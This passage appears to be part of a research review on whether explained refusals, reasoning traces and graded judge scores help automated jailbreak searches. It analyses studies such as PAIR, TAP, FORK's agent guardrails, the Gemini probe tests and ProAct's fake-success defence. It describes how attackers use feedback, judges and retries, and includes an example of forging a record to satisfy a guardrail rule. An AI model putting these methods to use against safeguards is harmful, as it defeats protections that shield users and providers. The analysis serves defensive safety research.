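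Reading the reasoning was common among the attacks that did need more attempts. On HarmBench, 28 per cent of the successes against o4-mini involved a revision based on the reasoning behind a refusal. That is 14 requests, yet only two fewer succeeded when the researchers hid the reasoning, so most of the 14 would probably have succeeded anyway. This contradicts a statement elsewhere in the paper that many attacks on the more robust models would fail without visible reasoning. (The frequencies themselves need some caution. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper reports revisions in 38 per cent of HarmBench successes, but also reports that 49 of 50 succeeded on the first attempt.)

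When the reasoning was hidden, the attack started again without using any explanation in the refusal itself. The comparison therefore measures how much reading the reasoning helps relative to making a fresh attempt. Fresh attempts evidently worked quite well, so an attack with a worse fallback would have lost more when the reasoning was hidden.

### Why the two results are so far apart

Some of the gap comes from the different starting points. A search needs at least one query, and the averages in *AutoRAN* were already below two with the reasoning hidden, so showing the reasoning could at most have halved them. Kaneko and Baldwin started from about a thousand queries, which left room for a much larger reduction.

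Limits on attempts can also hide the effect of a trace. Suppose a request takes 500 queries without a trace and 20 with one. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments would show a 25-fold reduction in queries. Liang and colleagues' attack gives up after ten attempts, so their experiments would record two failures, and the trace would change neither the success rate nor the average number of queries.

But the high starting success rate can't account for the whole difference. On HarmBench, 19 of the 50 requests to o4-mini needed more than one attempt. These took about 1.6 further queries each with the reasoning visible and about 2.2 with it hidden, assuming the same number needed more than one attempt when it was hidden. If every further attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was about 63 per cent with the reasoning visible and 46 per cent with it hidden. The same proportional improvement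 would reduce a search that normally takes a thousand queries to about 730, which is still far more than a few dozen.

The rest of the difference presumably comes from the attacks and the signals available to them. Kaneko and Baldwin's figures pool results from PAIR and a numerical search, and from jailbreaks and attempts to recover hidden or deleted text. A trace may be much more useful for recovering text, since it could contain parts of that text. Their attacker could also see token probabilities in some settings. Liang and colleagues varied only the reasoning, and their attack used it only after a refusal. The studies also had different targets and definitions of success, so it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed.

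*AutoRAN* seems more relevant to explained refusals, because its ablation specifically concerns the reasons for refusing. But a reasoning trace is an imperfect substitute for an explained refusal. It can include considerations that the model would leave out of a refusal, such as doubts about whether to refuse at all. A short refusal that names the offending element could also be clearer than a long trace that doesn't clearly identify one.

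### Changing only the wording

Neither study changed the wording of a refusal while keeping the decision to refuse fixed, and a literature search found no experiment that did so for jailbreaks of chat models.

The closest test is in *FORK*, a paper on guardrails for AI agents. These agents use tools on a person's behalf, for example to change a bank payment, and the guardrail checks each action before it takes effect. The attacker wants the agent to do something the user never asked for, and can alter the messages and tool results that reach the agent. When the guardrail rejects an action, the attacker and the agent both read the guardrail's message. In the main test, the attacker gets five attempts at each of 474 scenarios with a legitimate user, and the attack counts as a success if any attempt works.

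*FORK* contains two comparisons that changed only the guardrail's message and kept its decision rules the same. One used the open model Qwen3-32B with basic instructions as the guardrail. The other used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with additional rules, which the researchers had developed by running the guardrail against an attacker that read its messages.

| Guardrail | Message after a rejection | Attack success | User's task completed despite the attack |
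|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, basic instructions | Fixed | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, basic instructions | Explanation | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, developed rules | Fixed | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, developed rules | Explanation | 22.1% | 86.1% |

With the basic instructions, explanations let the attacker succeed in about 43 more of the 474 scenarios and helped the user very little. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although it comes from one guardrail model and one attacker model. The explanations were fairly cautious, since the instructions told the guardrail not to reveal how it detects attacks and not to suggest a fix that an attacker could satisfy just by claiming something. Less careful explanations might have helped the attacker more.

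With the developed rules, explanations gave the attacker no measurable advantage and the user completed far more tasks. So the harm in the first comparison seems to depend on what the explanations contained, or on how well the guardrail model wrote them. It isn't clear which mattered more, because the two pairs used different guardrail models and *FORK* has no version of Qwen3-32B with the developed rules and a fixed message.

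In a further test, the researchers developed the rules against an attacker that couldn't see the guardrail's explanations. The resulting guardrail let through 39.5 per cent of attacks from an attacker that could see them, compared with 31.1 per cent for a guardrail developed in the usual way with the same model. Producing safe explanations apparently requires developing the rules against an attacker that tries to exploit them. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the guardrails may have differed in how they decided what to block as well as in their explanations.

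These comparisons hold the guardrail's rules fixed, but its decisions can still differ, because a different message changes what the attacker and the agent do next and therefore which actions the guardrail judges. The agent can make an attack succeed by trying again after a rejection, even if the attacker has learned nothing. On AgentDojo, a separate set of tests whose prepared attacks never respond to messages, explanations still raised attack success from 1.2 to 2.7 per cent. Some of the 9-point rise in the main test may therefore have come from the agent. Showing the explanation to the agent and a fixed message to the attacker would separate the agent's effect from the attacker's.

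The wording of a refusal can also affect agents when there is no attacker. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) varied the one-line refusals that a search tool returned and recorded how often agents then declined to answer the question. Two agents declined, on average, 79.5 per cent of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7 per cent after an explanation and 92.5 per cent after a directive. A third agent almost never declined, whatever the tool returned, and searched more instead. Explanations made the first two agents somewhat more likely to stop than bare refusals did, so explanations do not always encourage another try.

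The effect in *FORK* also looks large compared with the effect of removing feedback altogether. *CoER* (2026) tested a trained attacker that plants instructions in the material an agent reads, with at most three attempts per task. When the attacker had no record of earlier attempts or of what the agent had done, its success rate fell from 38.75 to 29.57 per cent over 1,187 results. Removing all feedback therefore lowered success by about 9 points, roughly the same as the difference that explanations alone made in *FORK*. There, an attacker that received only a fixed message could still see which actions had gone through. The attackers, targets and numbers of attempts differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is another reason to suspect that the explanations did more than inform the attacker.

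*BypassGym* (2026) tested AI agents against security software rather than language-model safeguards. It found that the agents did no better overall at getting past the software with pass-or-fail feedback than with a single submission, but did somewhat better when they learned which checks had failed.

None of these experiments tests refusals that name a rule separately from refusals that name an element. *FORK* illustrates why the difference might matter. A user asks an agent to raise a rent payment after a notice from the landlord, and an attacker has added a new bank account to the notice. If the guardrail explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can forge the second record. If it explains that the request covers the amount of the payment and not the recipient, the agent can correct the payment, and the explanation gives the attacker no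 condition to meet. In five actual attempts at a version of this task, the agent never completed the rent increase after a fixed message and completed it four times with the developed explanations. The forged record appears only in the illustration, and *FORK* does not report success rates separately for the two kinds of explanation.

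## Learning from refusals compared with simply trying again

When Liang and colleagues hid the reasoning behind refusals from their attack, it went back to sending fresh requests and performed only slightly worse. Even a search that ignores every refusal is more likely to succeed the longer it runs. The baseline for an adaptive search is therefore the same number of independent retries.

Suppose each fresh attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. All T attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, so at least one succeeds with probability

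1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

If a single attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89 per cent of the time. An adaptive attack whose success rate rises from 20 per cent after one attempt to 70 per cent after ten therefore does worse than simply trying again, even though the rise looks like rapid learning from failures.

Retrying helps only if something varies between attempts. If a model always gives its most likely reply, resending a refused request brings the same refusal. Chao and colleagues set PAIR's target models to reply this way and let the attacker model's wording vary, so all the variation came from the requests. If the target's replies vary too, resending the same text can also get a different reply. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a mathematical model of repeated attempts, counts rewording and resending separately, as N versions of a request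 with M replies to each.

Another advantage of comparing an attack with repetitions of its own first step is that the attacker model and its instructions stay the same, which isn't the case when comparing two different adaptive attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks spread over a conversation, points out that such attacks differ in the requests they generate as well as in how they use feedback.

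### Why repetition slows down

The formula holds for a single request, and applying it to a success rate averaged across requests gives the wrong answer. If one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, the average success rate per attempt is again 20 per cent, but after ten attempts at each request, still only 20 per cent of the requests have succeeded.

Real collections of requests lie somewhere between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed data from a 2024 attack that made many independent attempts at each of 159 requests and learned nothing from the replies. On each request taken singly, the results followed the formula. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, and for most of the models it roughly fitted

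−log(ASR) ≈ a k⁻ᵇ,

where k is the number of attempts per request and a and b are constants that depend on the model. Once most requests have succeeded, the left-hand side is close to the share that haven't. If b were one half, an attacker would have to make four times as many attempts to halve that share. On a single request, by contrast, a fixed number of extra attempts halves the chance of failure every time.

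The average success rate rises more slowly as attempts continue because requests with a tiny chance of success per attempt, though few, make up a growing share of those that haven't yet succeeded. Meta's Llama 3 8B was the exception, and it supports this explanation. Every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no such group, and the average rose faster than the equation predicts.

*Escaping Alignment* disputes the equation and predicts that the average doesn't follow a clean power law. But it also assumes that some requests are harder than others, which is enough to produce diminishing returns. As the easy requests succeed and drop out, the attacker is left with the hard ones, so successes become rarer even though its chance on each request stays the same.

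### The Gemini experiment

Google DeepMind compared an adaptive search with simply trying again while testing its monitors for cyberattack requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. The team tested them with an adaptive attack modelled on PAIR. An attempt succeeded only if the monitor failed to flag the request and the target model then gave a harmful answer.

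After a failed attempt, the attacker model received feedback on whether the attempt had got past the monitor and whether it had got past the target model. This feedback identified the layer that had stopped the attempt, so it was slightly more than one bit, but it included no reason from either layer.

An attacker model can appear to succeed by rewriting a harmful request until it is harmless. To avoid counting such cases, the researchers had an automated judge compare each answer with one that a version of Gemini without safety training had given to the original request. An answer counted as a success only if it was at least as harmful as Gemini's.

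They took 100 requests at random and ran the attack 20 times on each, with up to ten steps per run. If M of the 20 runs succeeded at the first step, they estimated that T independent repetitions of that step would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − M/20)ᵀ.

They compared this with how often the adaptive runs had actually succeeded by step T, and added up the results over the 100 requests. Repetition succeeded more often at every length from two steps to ten.

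The calculation treats each request separately, so it avoids the error of applying the formula to an average. If anything, it underestimates how often repetition succeeds. Suppose a fresh attempt at a request works 5 per cent of the time, so that at least one of ten attempts would succeed 40 per cent of the time. There is a 36 per cent chance that none of 20 runs succeeds at the first step, in which case the estimate for that request is zero. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the 20 runs, the formula gives about 34 per cent rather than 40. A better estimate would put repetition further ahead.

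The team then tried to improve the attack with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that rewrites programs and prompts and keeps the versions that score best. This raised first-step success from 20 to 26 per cent, but repetition still did better at every length. In a last variant, the attacker model also saw a random selection of successful and failed attempts from other runs. The adaptive search then did better than repetition, but Kramár and colleagues call the margin negligible. A real attacker may not get even this gain, because if the other runs were aimed at the same request, an attacker who already had a success from one of them would have no reason to continue.

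The researchers dropped the adaptive steps and used single attempts for their main results. They don't explain the finding and say only that it doesn't contradict the work on PAIR, because Chao and colleagues never compared PAIR with repetition.

An attacker model that sees its failed requests may write more of the same kind instead of ignoring them, which could explain why the extra information made an attack worse. Suppose a fresh attempt works 20 per cent of the time and a revised one only 10 per cent. One fresh attempt followed by nine revisions then succeeds 69 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent for ten fresh attempts. The cumulative success rate still rises with each revision, so without the comparison nobody would notice that the revisions were doing harm.

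The experiment covers one kind of request and one attack design, and the paper doesn't quantify the gap. Combining results across requests could also hide some requests where feedback helped. The paper's main text is more cautious than its appendix, saying only that the adaptive method was not significantly better than a single attempt. Still, this is a more direct test than most, because only the use of feedback changed. It suggests that learning which layer refused helps an attacker model of this kind very little. A refusal with an explanation would provide more information, but that information would first have to make up for whatever the attacker model loses by revising instead of starting again.

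### Short lines of attempts in PAIR

Chao and colleagues observed part of this pattern in 2023. Their method, PAIR, runs N separate lines of attempts, each up to K queries long. Every line starts without feedback, so a search with many short lines is close to independent retries, while one with a few long lines depends heavily on learning from replies.

"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" tested lines of up to 12 queries, in which the attacker model revises its prompt after each reply. Success was most likely on the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. In lines of more than 50 queries, performance dropped because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. The main experiments used 30 lines of three queries each. Of the 90 queries this allows, 30 are first attempts, written before the attacker model has seen any reply in that line.

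Even so, they describe the exchange between attacker and target as critical to the method. Their closest test of this removed the step in which the attacker model writes an assessment of its previous attempt. Success against the open model Vicuna fell from 93 to 87 per cent, and average queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. But the same attacker and target scored 88 per cent with 10.0 queries in the paper's comparison of attacker models. If that was a rerun of the same set-up, success varied between the two runs by about as much as it fell when the step was removed, and the number of queries varied by more. The attacker also still received the target's replies and the scores, so the test measured the value of reflecting on feedback rather than of receiving it.

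The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and a current attacker model may handle a long record of failures better. But the Gemini experiment used much newer models and showed no sign that longer lines had become worthwhile.

### Three Claude models in 2026

In a 2026 evaluation, researchers attacked three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, with 7,826 forbidden requests in ten categories. A panel of five other models re-examined every reply that the attack's own judge had counted as a success. The researchers accepted a success if at least four panel models agreed.

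All three models were tested on the full set of requests with both TAP and one-shot persuasion, which rewrites a request to make it more persuasive without using the target's replies. The last column of the table shows how many one-shot attempts would match TAP if all requests were equally hard, calculated with the formula for independent retries.

| Target model | TAP | One-shot persuasion | One-shot attempts needed to match TAP |
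|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 3 |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 2 |

The evaluators conclude that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones. Their strongest evidence is that requests disguised by fixed transformations succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time. But those requests were also written differently from TAP's, so the gap doesn't show what feedback contributed. TAP's lead over persuasion doesn't show this either, because TAP ran for up to three steps and could send several requests at each, which gave it more chances as well as more information.

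The last column suggests that a few repeated attempts might be enough to close the gap for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Because real requests differ in difficulty, the true numbers would be higher, possibly much higher. Thirteen attempts is a larger number, but a search that branches at every step may well make that many. The evaluation has no arm that repeats TAP's first step, so its results are consistent with both learning from refusals and simply trying again.

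### Where the successes fell

Slightly more than half of TAP's successes came at the first step (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1), before the attacker model had seen a reply. By the third step, few new requests were succeeding.

These counts don't match the confirmed results. The panel confirmed 393 TAP successes against Fable 5 and 685 against Fable 5.1. The count for Fable 5 is 84 too high, possibly because it includes successes that the panel later rejected. The count for Fable 5.1 is 15 too low, which rejected successes can't explain. The proportions probably reflect the general pattern, but not its exact size.

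Errors by the attack's own judge may have exaggerated the pattern. The most lenient member of the panel confirmed 66.5 per cent of the replies that this judge had flagged, and the strictest confirmed 20 per cent. A TAP search normally stops when its judge reports a success, so a false report at the first step removes the chance of a real success at the second or third. The panel also couldn't correct for successes the judge had missed, because it saw only the flagged replies.

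Comparisons between the models need similar care. The evaluators switched to a newer attacker model before the round against Fable 5.1, and in the TAP round against Fable 5.1 the attacker also acted as judge. Some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness may therefore come from a better attacker. The evaluators reply that a better attacker wouldn't explain why TAP's success in one category of requests nearly halved. This is a reasonable argument that the target changed too, but it doesn't show how much each change affected the results.

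The evaluators also read a small sample of the persuasion attempts confirmed to have succeeded against Fable 5.1. In about a fifth, the model opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied the harmful material. A program that checked only the opening would have recorded these as refusals and kept searching, so even one-bit feedback can be wrong.

### Easy and hard requests

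The evaluators infer from the early successes that an attacker gains less and less from further iterations. This describes the results correctly, but it doesn't show that feedback is useless, because the same pattern can appear when feedback helps a great deal.

In this hypothetical example, an attacker makes up to three attempts at each of 100 requests, some easy and some hard. Each attempt at an easy request works 60 per cent of the time, and a first attempt at a hard one works 5 per cent of the time. In the first row of the table, the attacker learns nothing from failures. In the other two rows, feedback from the first failure raises the chance on hard requests to 10 per cent for the remaining attempts.

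| Requests | Effect of feedback | Successes at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Share at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy, 80 hard | None | 16.0 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 30.1 | 53% |
| 20 easy, 80 hard | Doubles the chance on hard requests | 16.0 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 37.2 | 43% |
| 40 easy, 60 hard | Doubles the chance on hard requests | 27.0 | 15.3 | 9.0 | 51.3 | 53% |

Successes fall from step to step in every row. In the first row, they fall because hard requests make up a growing share of the set, rising from 80 per cent at the start to 90 per cent after one failure and 96 per cent after two. Successes fall even when feedback doubles the attacker's chances on hard requests, because the loss of easy requests outweighs the improvement.

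The first and last rows have the same share of successes at the first step, close to the share in the Claude evaluation. That share alone doesn't show whether an attacker learns nothing or a lot. Repeating the first step on the same requests would show which. With 40 easy requests and 60 hard ones, three independent attempts would give about 46 successes instead of 51.

The benefit of feedback would also be larger in a longer search. If feedback raises the success rate on a hard request from 5 to 10 per cent per attempt, an attacker needs seven attempts instead of 14 for an even chance of success. A three-step limit hides most of that difference, and the ten-attempt limit in Liang and colleagues' experiments could do the same.

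In this example, bare refusals can also help an attacker decide when to switch requests. In the first row, a request that has failed twice has a 7 per cent chance of succeeding on the next attempt, while a new request from the same set has a 16 per cent chance. An attacker who would be satisfied with any success should therefore switch to a new request. That decision doesn't require knowing the reason for the refusals, which matters only to someone who wants an answer to one particular request.

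### Empty replies

Some refusals in the Claude evaluation contained no text. Across TAP and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 returned text in 91.0 per cent of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4 per cent and Fable 5 in 56.1 per cent. The evaluators recalculated the success rates using only the attempts that returned text.

| Target model | TAP, all attempts | TAP, answered attempts | Persuasion, all attempts | Persuasion, answered attempts |
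|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 10.13% | 3.00% | 3.07% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 9.74% | 0.42% | 0.69% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 12.07% | 7.63% | 9.50% |

When only answered attempts are counted, Fable 5 looks about as vulnerable to TAP as Opus 4.8. The evaluators conclude that TAP's lower overall success rate against Fable 5 came largely from the model declining to engage. This comparison doesn't show whether empty replies hinder a search.

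The recalculated rate can't support that, because it depends on whether the system refuses in words or returns a blank. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 50 harmful answers and 950 refusals. If every refusal is in words, the success rate among non-blank replies is 5 per cent. If the system blanks half of the refusals, the rate rises to 9.5 per cent, and if it blanks all of them, to 100 per cent. The attacker gets the same 50 harmful answers in each case. Fable 5's rise from 5.02 to 9.74 per cent is what we would expect if the model blanked about half of its refusals.

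The evaluation also doesn't report whether the attack program passed its attacker model the whole of each empty reply or only the blank text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the reply has no text, but a separate field gives the policy area and a sentence of explanation. The attacker model would have seen an explained refusal only if the program passed on that field. An empty reply also isn't always a refusal, since Anthropic's *handling stop reasons* describes empty responses that arrive with the signal for a normally completed answer.

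The way a program scores missing replies can steer a search. In early runs of the Gemini work, the scoring rule counted a missing reply as a success, and AlphaEvolve began to favour prompts that crashed the server. Kramár and colleagues changed the rule to count missing replies as failures.

In the Claude results, TAP improved most on one-shot persuasion against Fable 5, the model that sent the most blanks. It improved by a factor of twelve there, compared with about three for Opus 4.8 and barely more than one for Fable 5.1. If blanks deprived a search of useful information, the improvement against Fable 5 should have been the smallest. But persuasion had done so badly against Fable 5 that there was more room to improve, and TAP's additional queries would have helped even if the attacker model had read none of the replies. To isolate the effect of the blanks, the evaluators would have needed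 to run otherwise identical attacks on Fable 5 with its explanations shown and then hidden.

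## How attackers grade replies for themselves

The attacker controls the judge, so the search gets a score for every attempt even if the provider shortens its refusals or sends empty replies. Shorter refusals do leave the attacker model with less to read. How useful the score is depends on what the judge measures and how much the replies differ from one another.

### Three kinds of score

The simplest judge returns pass or fail. A graded judge returns a score, for example from 0 to 10, for how much harmful help the reply gives. A third kind rates several aspects of the reply separately.

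Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges used repeatedly in jailbreak research. Four return pass or fail, and two return a score from 0 to 1. Of those two, the judge that comes with the StrongREJECT requests gives every refusal 0 and rates other replies by how convincing and specific they are. The other, JADES, splits the request into smaller questions, scores the reply on each and combines the results.

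*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores replies on legitimization and enablement, which, judging by their names, mean treating a harmful act as acceptable and helping someone carry it out. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that sorts each reply by its stance, such as refusing, complying or doing some of both, and rates its relevance, specificity and completeness.

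The pupil's request for a review of *Emma* signed with the teacher's name shows how these scores differ. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Reply | Pass or fail | Graded, 0 to 10 | Several dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Fail | 0 | Refuses, with nothing else to rate |
| Refusal that names the signature | Fail | 0 | Refuses, with nothing else to rate |
| Three general sentences about the novel | Fail | 3 | Complies; relevant, but vague and incomplete |
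| Whole review, unsigned | Fail | 8 | Complies; relevant and specific, but incomplete |
| Whole review, signed | Pass | 10 | Complies; relevant, specific and complete |

The two refusals get the same scores because these judges measure how much of the requested answer a reply supplies, and neither supplies any. A reader would learn much more from the second, but a stated reason can help the search only if the attacker model also reads the refusal, as it does in PAIR.

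Graded scores give the attacker more information than pass-or-fail scores only when the target gives partial answers. Suppose 90 per cent of replies are refusals that score 0, 1 per cent are full answers that score 10, and the other 9 per cent are partial answers spread evenly over the scores from 1 to 9. The entropy, which is the upper limit on what a score can leak, is then 0.80 bits for the graded score and 0.08 bits for the pass-or-fail score. If the target refused outright instead of answering partially, both would be 0.08 bits.

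### Partial answers as a signal

Partial answers matter most when an attacker model learns from its scores. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. It was built to test the safeguards of a financial-services assistant and uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earned high scores. The attacker model writes 12 attacks for each goal, and training compares each attack with the other 11.

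If all 12 requests in a group get the same score, the system leaves the group out of training. Suppose 11 are refused and one gets a partial answer worth 0.3 out of 1. A pass-or-fail judge records 12 failures, so the attacker model learns nothing from the group. A graded judge scores the partial answer higher than the refusals, and training makes the attacker model more likely to write requests like the one that got it.

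For systems with an input filter, Liu and colleagues also give a better score to a request that passes the filter but that the model refuses than to one the filter blocks. This lets the attacker model learn to get past the filter before it gets any harmful answer. An outside attacker could use the same distinction only if the filter's refusals looked different from the model's. Liu and colleagues explain why they grade replies this way but don't measure how much it improves the attacks.

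In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the judge. Their search makes small changes to the wording of a request and keeps the best-scoring versions, with up to 1,000 queries per request. They tested four scoring methods on 100 requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model. The search succeeded on 1 per cent of requests with random scores, 2 per cent when the score counted words from the request in the reply, and 8 per cent when it measured how likely the target was to begin its reply with agreement. It succeeded on 59 per cent with a graded score for the harmfulness of the whole reply.

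Some of that gap may come from how the attack selects its final replies rather than how it steers the search. The attack uses the score for both, so a search with random scores could have obtained a harmful answer and thrown it away. The experiment also didn't include a pass-or-fail judge, so it doesn't show what grading adds to one-bit feedback.

The attack failed almost completely with random scores, whereas in the Gemini experiment, repeating the first step did better than learning from failures. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues use no attacker model. Their early attempts stay close to the original wording of a plainly forbidden request, while an attacker model can write something quite different each time.

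A judge can also supply a graded signal without using the target's reply, so a provider can't remove that signal by changing its refusals. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trains one AI agent to jailbreak another, and a judge scores how coherent the attack's strategy is, whether or not the attack succeeds. Removing that score cut the attacker's success rate on the hardest test tasks from 67.0 to 58.5 per cent.

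A defender can try to block partial answers. Tan and colleagues used their own judge as an output filter on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, where four attacks had succeeded on 45 to 86 per cent of requests. With the filter, success fell to between 1 and 4 per cent. This drop was almost guaranteed for their own attack, because it had selected replies using the same score as the filter. They also applied the filter only after each search had finished, so the result doesn't show how well a search would work if it never received partial answers.

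### Pass-or-fail and graded rewards compared

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares a pass-or-fail reward with a graded one, changing only the reward and keeping the training method the same. In the attack, which targets the open model Qwen3-8B, a small network learns which of 17 kinds of rewriting to apply next, and a separate model does the rewriting. The attack gets up to five turns per request.

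| Reward during training | Success | Average turns to success |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice of rewriting) | 64% | 4.53 |
| Pass or fail | 82% | 3.10 |
| GPT-4's score from 0 to 10 | 88% | 2.45 |
| The researchers' own signal | 96% | 1.71 |

Training with one-bit feedback raised success by 18 percentage points over random choice, and grading added another 6. Percentages elsewhere in the paper imply a test set of 150 requests. If this comparison used the same set, the 6-point gain is nine requests, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in seven. The number of turns also fell, which likewise suggests an improvement. The averages exclude the 6,000 training steps, which were run on other requests.

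The researchers' own signal is calculated from the target's attention, the internal values that determine how strongly each earlier word influences the next. The reward is higher when harmful words receive a small share of the attention paid to the prompt and a large share of the attention paid to the reasoning trace. Calculating it requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means open weights. An ordinary chat service doesn't give that access, so the wording of its refusals doesn't affect whether an attacker can get this signal.

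However, keeping a model's internals private gives only limited protection. Lin and colleagues sent prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B to two closed models. The prompts succeeded on 64.0 per cent of requests with OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker can therefore search on an open model, where no provider controls the feedback.

Tan and colleagues compared their search, which uses a multi-dimensional judge, with older attacks at ten queries per request. Their search succeeded on 19 per cent of 100 requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, against 15 per cent for TAP and 2 per cent for PAIR. The gain can't be credited to feedback alone, because the search also used a new way of choosing strategies, six parallel lines of attempts and restarts from the best attempt so far, and no test isolates the judge.

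### When the judge is wrong

A search relies on its judge's scores, so a wrong score may lead it to refine an unpromising attempt or discard one that worked. Random errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but consistent errors do more harm because a search that keeps its highest-scoring attempts will accumulate those the judge overrates.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people label 6,642 replies from five kinds of attack on four open models. A version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every reply as harmful. The labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22 per cent. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

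Mu found much better agreement. JADES matched the human labels on 92 per cent of one set of replies and 95 per cent of another, and StrongREJECT matched them on about 90 and 93 per cent. One reason for the difference is that Schwinn and colleagues used only replies that had already passed one judge. This excluded the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, which make up most of the replies in a search. Their results therefore describe the doubtful cases, where reliable scoring matters most.

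A judge that does well in a balanced test can still produce mostly false successes against a resistant target. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If half the replies are harmful, 95 per cent of its flags are correct, but if only one reply in a hundred is harmful, that share falls to 16 per cent. This may partly explain why the panel in the Claude evaluation rejected so many of the successes the attack's own judge had reported.

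Judges err in both directions. Maple and colleagues found that language models used as judges tended to flag safe replies as unsafe. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found the opposite error in three small chat models, which missed between 35 and 94 per cent of harmful replies. A classifier trained for the task missed under 3 per cent, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. When Gao added a single refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies that the chat models had judged correctly, the models reversed their verdict on 39 to 88 per cent of them. Such a judge could easily miss successful attacks like those on Fable 5.1 in which the reply opened with refusing language.

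False successes can also be concentrated in the hardest requests. An audit in *Escaping Alignment* found that on the 20 hardest requests, almost every reply its judge had counted as a jailbreak was harmless. The judge wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of the replies to each of these requests. At that rate, a search has an even chance of meeting a false success within 50 queries. Better feedback would also have the most room to help on these requests.

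Schwinn and colleagues report that replies didn't become clearly more harmful as attacks went on, which suggests that some attacks were mainly learning to raise the judge's scores. But people had labelled only flagged replies. If later attempts produced more flagged replies and the same share of them were harmful, the attack would still be getting a larger number of harmful answers. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports human checks on an attack trained against an imperfect judge. Correcting for false successes lowered the attack's success rate, but it still clearly outperformed its untrained version. An unreliable judge can therefore still guide a search, though less well than its scores suggest. A provider might try to make the judge less reliable, as *D-Judge* (2026) does by rewriting replies.

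### Scores and named reasons

A judge may sometimes misclassify explained refusals as harmful answers. The lowest level on Schwinn and colleagues' five-point scale is for replies that refuse and explain why, and human labellers gave the flagged replies this label more often than any other. If they applied that definition strictly, the first judge often misclassified explained refusals, perhaps because an explanation discusses the forbidden subject and so contains much more to misread than a bare refusal.

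None of these studies shows that giving a reason in a refusal helps an attacker. Wu and colleagues' search uses only the score, so a reason could affect it only by changing that score. Lin and colleagues' network receives the current prompt, the turn number, the previous kind of rewriting and a marker for whether the attack has ended, but not the target's replies. Tan and colleagues pass their judge's ratings to an attacker model, but they don't compare bare refusals with explained ones. The gains that Wu, Lin and their colleagues report from graded scores depend on rating how harmful a reply is, and a judge could still do that if a provider removed every reason from its refusals.

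*FORK*, which did vary the wording, uses a program to check whether the attacker's goal took effect in the test environment, so its comparisons don't depend on a judge's opinion of the replies.

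## Defences that send false or altered feedback

A provider can't change the attacker's judge, but it controls the replies the judge evaluates. If a search depends on those replies, falsifying them should make it fail. Several groups have built defences on this idea. Each defence also serves as an experiment, because the more a false signal hurts a search, the more the search must have relied on the true one. The results need careful interpretation, because a search can use a reply to decide whether to stop, which attempt to build on and, if the reply is an explained refusal, what to change. Nearly all the tests so far corrupt the information used for stopping and scoring.

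### ProAct's false successes

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, October 2025, revised February 2026) introduces ProAct, a defence that answers an attack with a response that falsely appears to be a successful jailbreak.

In the revised version, one model checks whether the target refused and, if it did, names the harmful topic. A second model then writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, such as a string of emoji presented as coded instructions. The second model receives the topic but not the request, so the request can't trick it into producing something harmful. A stand-in for the attacker's judge then evaluates the reply. If the stand-in rejects it, the stand-in outputs its reasons and the second model writes another, until a reply is accepted or the attempts run out.

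The October 2025 version instead used an analyser to check the request and the earlier conversation for harmful intent. ProAct sent a false reply whenever the analyser found such intent, even if the target would have answered, so this version also worked as a filter.

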